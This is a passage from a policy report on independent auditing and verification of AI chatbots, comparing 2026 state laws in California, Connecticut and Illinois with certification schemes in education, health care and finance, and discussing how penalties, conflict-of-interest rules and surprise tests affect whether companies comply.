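In Gujarat, more honest reports led to cleaner plants because the regulator could punish the worst offenders. A consortium has weaker penalties and can choose when to use them. It could limit that discretion by fixing the consequences in advance, for example with a rule that suspends the label of any failing product without a vote. Members would then have less opportunity to excuse a company that pays a large share of the dues.

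Automatic penalties will sometimes hit good products by chance. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent harmful answers, and a laboratory tests 200 answers from a chatbot whose true rate is 4 per cent. The laboratory would expect to find eight harmful answers, but it has about an 18 per cent chance of finding more than ten, which would put the chatbot over the limit. If the penalty required a second failure on fresh questions, the chance would fall to

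0.18 × 0.18 = 3 per cent

A chatbot with a true rate of 9 per cent would usually fail both times. The consortium could warn schools by publishing the first result while it waits for the second.

Public authorities can add consequences of their own, and at least four states passed laws on AI verifiers or auditors in 2026. Virginia's law only commissions a study of whether verifiers would be useful, according to Kalkar and colleagues. California's SB 813 lets a state agency designate expert verifiers. Its AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with state law to register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Connecticut created a pilot programme with up to five verifiers. Illinois made audits compulsory for the largest developers of advanced models, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that no other state with a similar law has done so. The details in the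 table come from the laws' texts, including the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*.

| Law | Who must have an audit | Who pays | What becomes public | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The company may, but not according to the result | Criteria for choosing verifiers | An audit is relevant but not decisive in a lawsuit over harm |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | The company may | A register of auditors; the audit report goes to the company | Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration |
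| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Not specified | Participation must be "transparent to the public" | Verification can be evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of advanced models, yearly from 2028 | The developer, but not according to the result | A redacted report within 30 days | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

Illinois has the strongest requirements. An auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses the auditor, can restrict note-taking and makes the redactions, which it must describe and justify. The auditor mainly examines whether the developer has followed the law and has adequate internal controls, so the report won't necessarily include a new test of the model. Illinois also charges developers a share of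 the state's costs under the law. These charges create a small pooled fund for the overseer, much like the PCAOB's, and don't pay the auditors.

AB 1405 has more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors can't audit systems they helped build, and individuals can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. A firm also can't assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law doesn't, so an auditor can seek a job there as soon as the audit ends.

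Legal benefits are another way to reward companies that submit to testing. An early version of SB 813 would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), leaving an injured person to prove otherwise. The final law treats an audit as one piece of evidence among others, which gives companies less reason to volunteer but also limits the damage a lenient verifier can do. In the condition p × L > c, a legal benefit increases L, because a company that loses its certificate also loses the benefit. It also makes a certificate more valuable to a company that doesn't deserve one.

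Connecticut limits the benefit of verification. A verified company can use its status as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for the risks the verification covered. It can't use that status against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

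The larger weakness in Connecticut's Act is that each organisation applying to be a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets, and the state decides whether to approve the applicant. This differs from the announcement by Fathom, an organisation that promotes the IVO model, that verifiers would assess products against safety standards set by the state. If one verifier allowed harmful answers up to 1 per cent of the time and another up to 3 per cent, a company with a rate of 2 per cent would have reason to choose the second. Officials could prevent this by requiring similar targets for similar products.

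They can also suspend a verifier if a model it approved causes the harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. This gives verifiers a reason to be careful, as paying for accuracy did in Gujarat, but suspension comes only after someone has been hurt. By contrast, a federal discussion draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

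No one will be able to judge these laws by their results for some time. Connecticut's pilot begins in October 2027, and the state must evaluate it by the end of 2028, when some verifiers may have been working for only a few months.

### Five schemes compared

The table compares five schemes from education, health care and finance on these features. "Not disclosed" means the scheme's main public documents don't make clear whether it has the feature.

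| Scheme | Does someone other than the tested company choose the tester? | Do outsiders share control of the standard? | Are there hidden or surprise tests? | Is there a public penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSAFE Industry Council | No test announced | Not disclosed | No test announced | None announced |
| Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' academy | Partly: for one study of how products perform for different students | Yes: the academy negotiated the terms | Not disclosed | Yes: revocation, after time to make repairs |
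| Joint Commission AI certificate | No: hospitals apply to the certifier and pay it | Yes: the certifier sets it, using guidance developed with CHAI | Not disclosed | Partly: a hospital can lose the certificate, but no refusal is public |
| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | No: banks assess themselves | Partly: regulators took part in an industry-led process | No: the framework has no product test | No |
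| Payment card security standard | No: large merchants choose their assessor, and most small ones assess themselves | Yes: card networks control it | No: merchants prepare for a scheduled assessment | Yes: contractual penalties and delisting |

None of the five is known to use hidden or surprise tests, although a consortium could introduce them without any change in the law.

The payment card standard shows how a scheme can be strict in some respects and weak in others. The card networks write demanding rules for merchants and can impose heavy costs after a breach, as they did with Genesco. But a large merchant usually hires its own assessor and knows when the assessment is due, so it can prepare for the visit and let controls lapse afterwards. In the compliance condition, the card networks have made L very large, but merchants' control over the assessment may keep p low.
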